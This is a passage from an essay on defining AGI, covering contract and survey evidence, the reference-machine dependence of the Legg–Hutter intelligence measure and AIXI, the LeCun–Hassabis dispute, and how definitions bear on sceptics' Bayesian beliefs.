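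Two months later they appear to have removed the clause. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison infers from the quoted wording that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. In late July, Malik (2026) listed the same terms in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* and described the link to AGI as over.

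The companies never had to decide whether any machine was an AGI, because they relied on dates and a cap instead. This does not show that Chalmers's method works. OpenAI said it wanted a simpler and more predictable agreement, but according to The Decoder, which cites The Information, the immediate cause was its plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service. Two companies can also rewrite a contract by agreement, but nobody can do that for the public argument about intelligence. Some researchers have nonetheless proposed dropping the term AGI.

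### How wording changes experts' forecasts

AI researchers give very different forecasts depending on how a survey describes human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025, provides the best evidence. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Respondents, assigned at random, answered different questions.

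One group of 1,714 respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which would exist when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 answered a question about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation's work better and more cheaply. Both questions included an instruction to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Respondents estimated either dates or probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

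The average forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037. Earlier rounds showed a similar gap, including the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
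| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This is strange, because occupations seem to consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. They also asked people how far their own area of AI had advanced towards the human level while they worked in it. Projecting that progress forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations.

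The change from "tasks" to "occupations" may not be the only cause. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that some people might have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. The same mistake appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field that describes the forecast for full automation as requiring economic deployment.

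A cleaner comparison in the same survey kept the definition fixed. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents to name the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. They asked the other half how likely it was to arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's, so changing only the form of the question doubled the forecast.

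These forecasts are three years old, and they are better evidence of how wording affects answers than of when such machines will arrive. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran another round in 2024, but it does not seem to have published the results.

The respondents were AI researchers, so the survey can't show how wording affects people who think that machine intelligence is impossible. It does show that two experts can seem to disagree by decades when they have only answered different questions. But wording doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because in both 2022 and 2023 the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence varied widely among people who had read the same definition of it.

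## Whether the measure is neutral between agents

Someone who doubts that machines can perform well enough might still want a fair way to compare them with people, and Legg and Hutter thought Υ provided one. In 2006 they wrote that Υ avoids the subjectivity of the Turing test, which needs a panel of judges. A year later they described the measure as objective and not at all centred on humans. The designers of an IQ test choose the puzzles and how much each one counts, so their culture affects the result. Υ includes every computable environment and takes its weights from program lengths. All the models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so Legg and Hutter considered computation more fundamental than the product of any one culture.

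Legg and Hutter acknowledged that their measure depends on the choice of reference machine. A different machine changes the program lengths, which can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple. Later results, some of them Hutter's own, show that without such a restriction the choice of machine can put any computable agent at or near the top of the ranking.

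### Why a few bits matter

Suppose a 500-bit translation program lets one computer run anything written for another. If an n-bit program produces an object on the second computer, a program of at most n + 500 bits produces it on the first. A translator in the other direction sets a similar limit. An object's Kolmogorov complexity can therefore differ between the two computers by at most a fixed number of bits, however complex the object is. This result is called the invariance theorem. A difference of 500 bits hardly matters for a photograph whose shortest program is ten million bits long.

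This protection is enough for some purposes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give the example of Solomonoff induction, a method that predicts sequences by favouring short programs. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long the sequence is.

The invariance theorem does not prevent the ranking of agents from changing with the choice of reference machine. Υ uses complexity as an exponent, so a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about 1,000. The theorem also allows the complexity of different environments to change by different amounts, so one may become much simpler while others become slightly more complex. A few bits make the largest difference for the simplest environments, which have the most weight.

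Changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of the specialist and the generalist in the earlier example. Suppose that the complexities of A, B and C are 5, 7 and 1 bits on a new reference machine, instead of 3, 5 and 10.

| Environment | Old K | New K | New weight | Specialist's weighted score | Generalist's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.0031 | 0.0188 |
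| B | 5 | 7 | 0.00781 | 0.0008 | 0.0039 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0.50000 | 0.5000 | 0.0500 |
| Total | | | | 0.504 | 0.073 |

The specialist now leads by almost seven to one, although the agents are the same and no complexity has changed by more than nine bits. C used to have 1/128 of A's weight and now has 16 times A's weight.

### Hibbard's proposition

The new machine in this example follows a recipe by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that one can choose any environment μ and any small margin ε, and then design a reference machine on which every agent's score satisfies

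V(π,μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π,μ)/2 + ε

In other words, an agent's universal intelligence is half its score in the chosen environment, plus almost nothing for everything else. The construction is simple:

1. Take any universal computer.
2. Make the one-bit program "1" compute the chosen environment, which gives that environment a weight of 1/2.
3. Put a fixed number of zeros in front of every ordinary program.
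4. Let any program with fewer zeros before its first 1 run forever without producing anything.

Each added zero halves the weight of the ordinary programs. With ten zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than 1/1,000. The machine is still universal, since it can run any ordinary program with the zeros added in front. The example above used two zeros, which is why A and B each became two bits more complex.

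If the chosen environment is chess against a strong opponent, Deep Blue scores nearly 0.5, about the maximum for any agent, while the crude learning program that Legg and Hutter ranked above it scores almost nothing.

Hibbard's machine is obviously rigged, but in a sense every reference machine singles out one environment. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that, under some weak technical conditions, any measure of this type equals performance in a single environment multiplied by a constant. That environment is like a lottery that draws another environment, with odds set by the weights, and then behaves like the one it drew. The range of environments Υ effectively covers depends on those odds.

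Even a reference machine that wasn't chosen to favour any agent puts most of the weight on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. Hibbard also questions whether Occam's razor justifies this weighting, because the razor favours short answers, while the programs in Υ serve as questions, and longer programs are harder questions. He concedes that with infinitely many environments the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

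### An AIXI that does nothing

Hutter and Jan Leike, then his doctoral student, studied how a bad reference machine could affect AIXI. They used a slightly different version of Υ that gives later rewards less weight and covers a somewhat larger set of environments.

It is easy to design a measure on which AIXI fails. Consider an environment that gives no reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever if it is any other. If a reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, and any margin, however small, there is a reference machine on which that behaviour scores within that margin of the top score.

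One can also leave the measure alone and give AIXI a bad reference machine of its own, which determines its prior, the weights it puts on environments. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior" that puts about 99% of the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some rule, such as doing nothing, and gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. While the agent obeys, it sees the same things it would see in the normal environment, so no observation can lower the 99%. AIXI therefore expects at most 0.0099 from breaking the rule, and it obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. If the rule is a bad one, AIXI can score close to the lowest possible Υ on the original measure.

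Pareto optimality, a criterion used in economics, compares agents without any weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this criterion, but he and Leike later showed that every other agent does too. Any two different agents have a first point at which they act differently. For either action, some environment rewards it forever and the other never, so each agent does better than the other in some environment.

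Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", meaning that the ranking of agents depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. They also call AIXI "a relative theory", though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) treats the result as a symptom of a wider problem. How software behaves depends on the interpreter that runs it, so any claim about the performance of the software alone is subjective. The paper proposes an account of intelligent behaviour meant to allow objective claims.

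### The search for a natural machine

Nobody would choose Hibbard's machine or a dogmatic one for an honest comparison. An obvious remedy is to allow only natural machines, but that requires a definition of "natural".

In a 2010 paper, Markus Müller tried to derive a stable probability for each universal computer from the lengths of the programs that let these computers simulate one another. Leike and Hutter call his attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful", because no such stable distribution exists.

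A more modest idea is to start with a trusted machine and accept only machines with short translations to and from it. As Leike and Hutter observe, someone still has to choose the trusted machine. This restriction also might not exclude much. Their dogmatic machine with a margin of 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to run the trusted machine's programs. The translation in the other direction has to include the rule that AIXI obeys, but that rule can be as short as "do nothing".

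*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions picking the universal machine with the fewest internal states. But a machine can have fewer states if it is given more symbols, so someone has to decide how to weigh states against symbols.

Alexander and colleagues instead look for machines with desirable properties, such as symmetry between rewards and punishments. Requiring symmetry would rule out some lopsided machines but leave a great many others. For example, a symmetric machine could still give nearly all the weight to two environments, chess and a version of chess that rewards losing.

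Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that no canonical universal machine exists and explain that different machines would favour different abilities. A machine that resembled the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, while one like Prolog would favour logical rules. A very simple machine would favour small mathematical and logical puzzles, like those in some IQ tests. Ideally, they would like a machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge counted in proportion to how likely an agent was to meet it, but such a machine would be much harder to build.

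For their prototype test they chose a simple machine based on BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. The test generates programs at random, uses each one as an environment and averages the agent's rewards. It needs no separate weights, because each extra bit in a program halves the chance of generating it. The test uses one random bit to determine whether to reverse all the rewards in an environment, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

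Legg and Veness expected the choice of machine to affect the results, but perhaps not enough to make a useful test impossible. They thought very powerful agents like AIXI would do well on any machine if they could practise on sample environments first. Leike and Hutter's traps don't contradict this, since they catch an AIXI that has had no practice. Legg and Veness agreed that the choice of machine is important for more limited agents, which include every real one.

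Hibbard's own remedy goes further in the same direction. He would write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and set a minimum and maximum program length. The range of environments would then be more like the physical world. Hibbard says that people's idea of intelligence comes from using their minds in that world. This seems a sensible way to build a test, but it means giving up the claim that mathematics alone can supply the weights.

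### No free lunch

A measure of intelligence can't usefully give every environment equal weight, though that would perhaps be the fairest policy. The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, shows that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems with equal weights.

For example, suppose an agent sees two bits and has to guess the third. There are eight possible three-bit sequences, and each opening pair is followed by 0 in one and 1 in another. If all eight count equally, every guessing rule is right half the time, even one that expects the opposite of whatever came before.

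Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that act. He considered finite environments that never return to the same state, and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state, there is another that gives 0 for that action in that state and is otherwise identical. The agent can be in that state only once, so it cannot learn which of the two environments it is in before it acts. Every agent therefore gets the same average reward over the whole set.

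Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, took the theorem to show that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to Υ, because Υ doesn't give all environments equal weight. They granted that a more general theorem might one day limit how well any computable agent could score, which would suggest that their definition was too broad, but they knew of no such theorem.

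Their reply is correct, but it also means that Υ can rank agents only because it favours some environments, and the reference machine determines which. If only a fixed number of rounds count, Leike and Hutter can even build a reference machine that scrambles the agent's actions so that every agent gets the same score.

### The proposal to replace AGI

The same theorem appears in a recent argument against the idea of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, want the field to give up the term AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that people think it is general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

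Their main example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He is much better than other people, but a programmer can write a program that beats him easily without much difficulty. So in their view he is good at chess only by human standards, and humans are bad at chess. Walking is hard for machines, but people find it easy because their ancestors' survival depended on it.

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to describe a feasible goal, be consistent and provide a way to measure progress. They classify Legg and Hutter's definition as "Not Feasible" because no system with finite resources could be strong in all computable environments. They argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero.

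This only slightly weakens the case for Υ, which ranks agents by degree and so can be useful even if no agent comes near the maximum. The argument about energy also assumes that the tasks matter equally, but a finite list of environments carries nearly all the weight in Υ, and an agent with limited energy could concentrate on those.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, but they object to calling such an ability general or comparing it with the human level. They expect the best systems to be specialists, and write that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry.

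But they don't define "useful", and say that their argument is largely independent of whether usefulness is judged by economic value, social agreement or other criteria. That choice is the main difficulty for a neutral measure, because somebody has to decide which tasks count, just as somebody has to choose the reference machine for Υ.

The case for specialists also looks weaker than it might have a few years ago. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by frontier AI systems, ranging from mathematical proofs to translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection and say that some models that seem general do best because they send different tasks to different specialised parts.

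Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied to LeCun in December 2025, after LeCun dismissed general intelligence on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes Hassabis as saying that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it has to learn. But he called brains "extremely general" because, with enough time, memory and data, their architecture could in theory learn anything computable. He thought the same of the large AI models that companies adapt to many purposes. As for Carlsen, Hassabis found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

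Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they aren't confusing the two, since humans have neither. They say that even if a brain could in principle compute anything, people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Much of this disagreement is about what "general" means. Hassabis claims that humans could learn anything computable given unlimited time and memory. He effectively concedes that they can't do well at most possible tasks within real limits, which is the kind of generality LeCun cares about. They may still disagree about whether brains have the first kind, which Goldfeder and colleagues call far from obvious. But the first kind is a weak basis for praising the brain, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run any learning program.

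### What sceptics could make of this

In-principle sceptics seldom mention these results, and most don't need them to make their case. Searle's followers would deny that a program understands anything, no matter what the weights were. Goldfeder and colleagues treat Searle's question as outside their scope because it offers no test that could guide engineering.

Searle's followers could still use the results against the claim that Υ captures what intelligence is. Changing the reference machine used to measure program lengths can reverse the order in which Υ ranks two agents, but it doesn't affect whether someone understands Chinese. Legg and Hutter's defenders might reply that temperature also depends on a choice of scale, but switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two objects is hotter.

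The results matter more to people like Landgrebe and Smith, who predict that machines will fail. "No computer will ever have as high a Υ as a person" is not a definite prediction until someone names the reference machine. For any margin, however small, there is a reference machine on which a program that does nothing scores within that margin of the maximum, so no person could beat it by more than that. On any reference machine, a large enough look-up table like Block's can get almost the maximum score, so a sceptic who used Υ would have to limit the prediction to computers that people could actually build. It is easier to name particular tasks, as Landgrebe and Smith did with conversation.

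A person's Υ depends on the reference machine as much as a program's does, so these results don't favour people over computers and aren't evidence that machines can't be intelligent. Also, if one agent does better than another in each of the environments A, B and C, no choice of weights for those three can reverse the order.

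## Whether a definition shows that an intelligent machine can be built

Suppose everyone agreed on a reference machine, so that Υ gave every agent a definite score. Someone might then argue that machines can be intelligent:

1. Intelligence is what Υ measures.
2. Υ gives a score to every agent, including every computer program.
3. Some agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score.
4. Therefore a machine can be intelligent.

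Legg and Hutter don't argue that a definition of intelligence shows that an intelligent machine can be built, but people who cite AIXI against sceptics sometimes come close to arguing this. Sceptics like Searle would reject the claim that Υ measures intelligence, but the argument fails even if they accept that claim.

### From a score to a machine

Υ gives every program a score, but that doesn't show that anyone can build a program with a high score, just as a temperature scale doesn't show that anyone can build an oven hot enough to melt tungsten. No sceptic denies that even a program that always takes the same action has a Υ above zero, since some environments reward the agent whatever it does.

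The argument can't reach a conclusion that sceptics would dispute without a threshold above which an agent counts as intelligent. Υ doesn't supply one, and Hutter prefers a graded measure partly because any threshold would be arbitrary. The human score is the obvious choice, but nobody knows what it is.

AIXI would pass any threshold that an agent can pass, but it isn't a machine. Legg and Hutter count any rule for choosing actions as an agent, even if no computer can follow it, and no computer can follow AIXI's. AIXI has to consider every program that might be producing its observations, and some programs run forever without producing anything. No general method can identify all of those programs, so there would be no sure way to tell when a computer had finished working out AIXI's next action. Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) that a computer could make a series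 of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, but this would be extremely slow, and nobody could tell when the guesses had settled.

The proof that AIXI has the highest Υ covers a much larger class of agents than machines. Physicists know that nothing can go faster than light, but an engineer can't work out from this how fast a car can go.

A defender could partly repair the argument with a look-up table like Block's. A large enough finite table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, and a computer can follow any finite table. So for every score below AIXI's, there is a program that beats it. But this program exists only as a mathematical possibility, because nobody could store the table or find out what to put in it.

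Legg and Hutter left open whether an intelligent machine can be built. They allowed that people might score above a limit on what feasible machines can score, which they thought would prove that people have an incomputable element. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because an enormous lookup table could still match or almost match any person's score. Such a result would show only that people can do something that no feasible machine can. But in the case Legg and Hutter described, their definition is correct and no machine that anyone could build performs as well as a person.

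### Four meanings of "possible"

People who say that an intelligent machine is possible may mean that it is definable, computable, practical or already built. An agent is definable if someone can state exactly what it would do, computable if a program could do the same with unlimited time and memory, and practical if a computer that people could really make would do it fast enough to be useful.

Hutter designed a computable relative of AIXI called AIXItl. The letters t and l stand for limits on how long a program may run before each action and how long the program itself may be. There is also a limit on the length of proofs. AIXItl works roughly as follows:

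1. Before starting, it goes through every possible proof up to the limit. It keeps each program that it can prove never overestimates its own future reward.
2. In each round, it runs all the programs it has kept. Each one proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

AIXItl requires a proof that a program doesn't overestimate its rewards, because otherwise it would keep choosing the program with the most inflated estimates. With this requirement, Hutter could prove that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program that stays within the limits and has such a proof. For this result, he ranked programs by the rewards they estimate, not by Υ. The result doesn't cover programs that act well but lack such a proof.

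Each round can take about 2^l × t steps, so each extra bit allowed in a program's length doubles the time. A limit of 100 bits, the length of about 12 typed characters, allows roughly 10^30 programs. If each one ran for a billionth of a second, a single round could last 40 trillion years, almost 3,000 times the age of the universe. The search for proofs usually takes even longer.

Hutter's theorem doesn't show that any program is intelligent. In his words, AIXItl is a solution "if there exists a computable solution to some or all AI problems at all". He says the basis of AI is the assumption that a powerful enough computer can behave intelligently, and he refers readers to Lucas and Penrose for the opposite view. The theorem can't be used against them because it relies on that assumption, which they reject.

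Hutter thinks he has made progress by reducing AI to "(mere) computational questions", but these may be most of the problem. For example, the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. An agent that knows the distances and has unlimited time can check every route, but Hutter admits that this contributes nothing to a practical solution. AIXI could also easily break the widely used RSA encryption, in the sense that it would have very little to learn from experience. It would still have to find the prime factors of a huge number, and the theory doesn't count the time this takes.

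### The version that played Pac-Man

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built and tested a simplified version of AIXI that could run on a real computer. AIXI considers every possible future, but their program samples some futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones. It also replaces AIXI's set of all computable environments with a combination of many simple models, each of which predicts the next bit of experience from the most recent bits, up to 96 in these experiments.

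Veness and colleagues gave the same program several small problems without telling it the rules. The problems included tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, a maze containing cheese, a choice between two doors with a tiger behind one, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always played rock again after winning with it. The program came close to the best possible performance on all of these, and did at least as well as two rival learning programs.

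The program needed a lot of practice. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, the second player can win at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average against a perfect opponent. The program got close to this after about five million steps of experience. Tic-tac-toe took 500,000 steps, and the program then needed about four seconds to choose each move on a workstation of the time.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the player could see only nearby walls and whatever lay in a straight line. The program learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

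Veness and colleagues said it would be unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound. They also had to make it act at random from time to time while it learned. In theory AIXI calculates when exploring is worthwhile, but that calculation required too much computation. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the method to make it easier for programmers to supply background knowledge.

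| Agent | Definable | Computable | Affordable | Built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Table with nearly AIXI's score | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AIXItl, with useful limits | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Program by Veness and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 2012 Hutter wrote that this program had silenced the criticism that his approach was only a theory. That is fair, since the theory had led to a program that could learn several games. But the program did well because Veness and colleagues had replaced the parts of AIXI that make it powerful, and sceptics had never denied that a computer could learn tic-tac-toe. The AI systems that were proving new theorems in 2026 are far better evidence of what machines can do, and their developers built them by training large neural networks, not by approximating AIXI directly.

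### Why a very powerful predictor can't be simple

AIXI has a short, elegant definition, but Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that there are limits to how close an equally elegant program can come to AIXI's performance.

He considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next bit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any such program, one can construct a sequence it never learns by working out each prediction and writing down the opposite. For instance, a program might predict 0 first and then always predict that the last bit will repeat. It would get every bit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … wrong.

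A sequence that defeats a given predictor can be generated by running the predictor and reversing its answers. This takes only one short instruction beyond the predictor itself, so a simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence. A program that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. Legg showed that such programs exist and needn't be much more complex than this.

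Legg also proved that we can't mathematically identify the most powerful predictors. Suppose someone could prove that a particular program learns to predict every sequence of up to a million bits of complexity. A short program could then go through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the predictor. But this would give the predictor a short description, when it must have a complexity of about a million bits. So there can't be such a proof. Legg estimated that such proofs become impossible at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

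These results also apply to agents that act, because they have to predict the consequences of their actions. Legg concluded that developing very general prediction programs must at some point become mainly experimental.

This makes it harder to get from an elegant definition to a powerful machine by mathematics alone, but it gives sceptics little support. A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, and large language models take up billions of bytes, so complexity alone is no obstacle. The sequences that require complex predictors are also practically impossible to compute. Legg showed that one fixed, fairly simple program can learn any sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute for all large enough n, though the program itself is hopelessly slow. The theorem would count against human-level machines only if people could learn sequences that such machines could not, and nobody has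 shown that they can.

### An argument about whether AIXI is a definition

In one online argument, an essayist claimed that artificial general intelligence would be of little use. He also thought that nobody could define superhuman intelligence, because people disagree too much about who is most intelligent. A commenter replied that AIXI was already such a definition, and that an agent was intelligent only to the extent that it approximated AIXI.

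The essayist answered that a definition isn't a definition if nobody can use it to build an intelligent agent. He compared such a definition to string theory, which he thought had almost no experimental evidence. He also doubted that any computer could model enough of the world, because he said a supercomputer took days to simulate even a few nanoseconds in the life of a single gene.

The commenter accepted that nobody could build AIXI but thought this objection would rule out most of engineering. Calculating the exact area under a curve would mean adding up infinitely many pieces, yet engineers manage very well with approximations. The commenter added that programs based on AIXI had already shown some intelligent behaviour. The essayist replied that parrots can also learn simple language tasks, but that this is no reason to build language technology out of parrots.

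Someone else asked why the commenter had called AIXI "possible" if this meant only that people could write it down. This critic argued that AIXI doesn't show that general optimisation is possible if nobody can make a perfect general optimiser out of atoms. The commenter replied that a machine doesn't have to be perfect to be dangerous to people.

The commenter was right that a definition of intelligence doesn't have to explain how to build an intelligent machine, just as the definition of randomness doesn't have to provide a test for it. The essayist was also right to want more than a definition before believing that such a machine could be built. He seems to have meant by "definition" something that would help people build one, so the two disagreed partly about what the word meant.

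They also had a real disagreement about approximation. For integrals, mathematicians can prove how quickly the error shrinks as they add up more rectangles. The area under the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/3, and just ten rectangles, each as high as the curve at its midpoint, give 0.3325, which is within 0.3%. Nobody has a similar guarantee for approximating AIXI with a practical amount of computation. AIXItl should approach AIXI as its limits on time and program length rise, but the computation it needs doubles with every extra bit of length. The commenter, who gave the human brain as an example, could still have been right that good approximations exist. But in-principle sceptics dispute that a computer can do what a brain does.

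Neither side persuaded the other. The commenter told the essayist to read a long series of introductory essays, and the essayist said he understood the commenter's position no better than when they began.

### Arguments from simulating a brain

In 2012, Hutter referred readers to a 1996 book by Chalmers and to Legg's doctoral thesis for answers to the in-principle objections to machine intelligence, rather than resting the case on his definition. He thought optimists had answered all the objections but that the issue "remains unsettled" because they hadn't produced a superhuman AI.

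A more direct argument for the possibility of intelligent machines starts from the brain:

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. Everything that a person's brain does is a physical process that some program could simulate as accurately as necessary.
3. Therefore a computer could respond to any situation as that person would, or at least with the same probabilities.

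The argument doesn't depend on Υ. The simulation would have practically the same score as the person on every reference machine, so nobody needs to know the person's score.

Legg and Hutter's argument for including only computable environments in Υ also supports the claim that brains are computable. They argue that standard physics contains no law that a computer couldn't simulate. Quantum and chaotic systems can be extremely hard to compute, but they are still computable. A quantum computer may be faster than an ordinary one, but it can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't eventually compute. Legg and Hutter accept that the universe might be incomputable, and mention that some people believe it is because of free will. But because all known physics is computable, they would still expect a computable approximation to be extremely accurate in a huge range of situations.

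If the known laws of physics are computable and brains obey them, that supports the possibility of AI more than a mathematical definition of intelligence does. It isn't proof, because physicists might one day discover an incomputable process in the brain. But anyone who relies on that possibility needs evidence for it, and the argument from Gödel's theorem provides none unless people can always recognise which formal systems are consistent.

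A look-up table could imitate one person for a lifetime even if brains were incomputable, but it would need a separate entry for every possible course of events. The size of a brain simulation depends instead on how much detail of the brain it has to include. A simulation might therefore be small enough to run in practice, though the argument above doesn't show that it is. Brains run on about 20 watts, so a physical system can achieve human-level performance using little energy, but it doesn't follow that a digital computer can.

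Chalmers goes further in his emulation argument, predicting that people will one day be able to build such a machine and that it will be intelligent. Engineers wouldn't have to understand how the brain produces intelligence if they could copy its parts and connections accurately enough. Legg's theorem is no obstacle to this, because copying a powerful agent doesn't require a proof that it is powerful.

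In-principle sceptics reject different parts of these arguments, while some other critics of functional definitions or current methods needn't reject any part.

| Who | What they reject |
|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | That a computer could do everything a human mind does |
| Feser | That human thought is an entirely physical process |
| Landgrebe and Smith | That anyone could obtain a good enough model of a brain |
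| Followers of Searle | That an emulation would understand anything just by running |
| Block | Nothing, necessarily |
| Sceptics about present methods | Nothing |

An emulation would copy the brain's processing as well as its behaviour, so Block could accept the whole argument and still reject Υ. Van Rooij and colleagues aren't in the table because their theorem is about learning from examples of human behaviour, which a copy of a brain wouldn't have to do.

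Landgrebe and Smith's objection is the most important one for engineers. No definition of intelligence will answer it, because the objection depends on what people can find out about brains. But a failure to emulate brains wouldn't show that AI is impossible, since engineers might build an intelligent machine another way.

A successful emulation wouldn't satisfy Searle's followers, who would say that it only simulates understanding, as the Chinese room does. Υ could make a difference only at this step. Anyone who accepts Υ as the definition of intelligence has to agree that an accurate emulation is as intelligent as the original person, because the two would have the same score. But Searle's followers reject Υ for the same reason they deny that the emulation understands.

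## How prior beliefs limit what a definition can change

Most in-principle sceptics should barely change their views after learning a definition of intelligence, even if they don't object to it, because they learn very little from it about what machines can do. Probability theory makes this precise by representing the strength of a belief as a number between 0 and 1 and giving a rule for how far new evidence should change it.

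### Two sceptics and Bayes's rule

The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister, and is easiest to use with odds. Someone who gives a claim a 5% chance puts the odds at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Evidence changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

The old odds are the person's prior, here meaning their opinion about the claim rather than the weights on environments inside Υ. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If the evidence was equally probable whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

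Legg and Hutter's equation defining intelligence provides almost no evidence that machines can be intelligent. They would have been about as likely to publish it if no machine could ever be intelligent, since researchers can want a target whether or not they can reach it. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and a sceptic who thought machine intelligence had a 5% chance of being possible before reading their paper should still think so afterwards, give or take a little.

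Suppose two sceptics each think there is a 5% chance that machines can be intelligent, and then see a machine perform well at a very broad range of tasks. Both think there was a 90% chance of seeing this if machines can be intelligent, but they disagree about how likely it was if machines can't. One, like Landgrebe and Smith, expected machines to fail and says 5%. The other, closer to Searle, thinks a clever program could do all this without any intelligence and says 80%.

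| | Expected failure | Expected imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 5% |
| After learning the definition | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of the performance if machines can be intelligent | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of the performance if they can't | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 18 | 1.125 |
| After seeing the performance | 49% | 5.6% |

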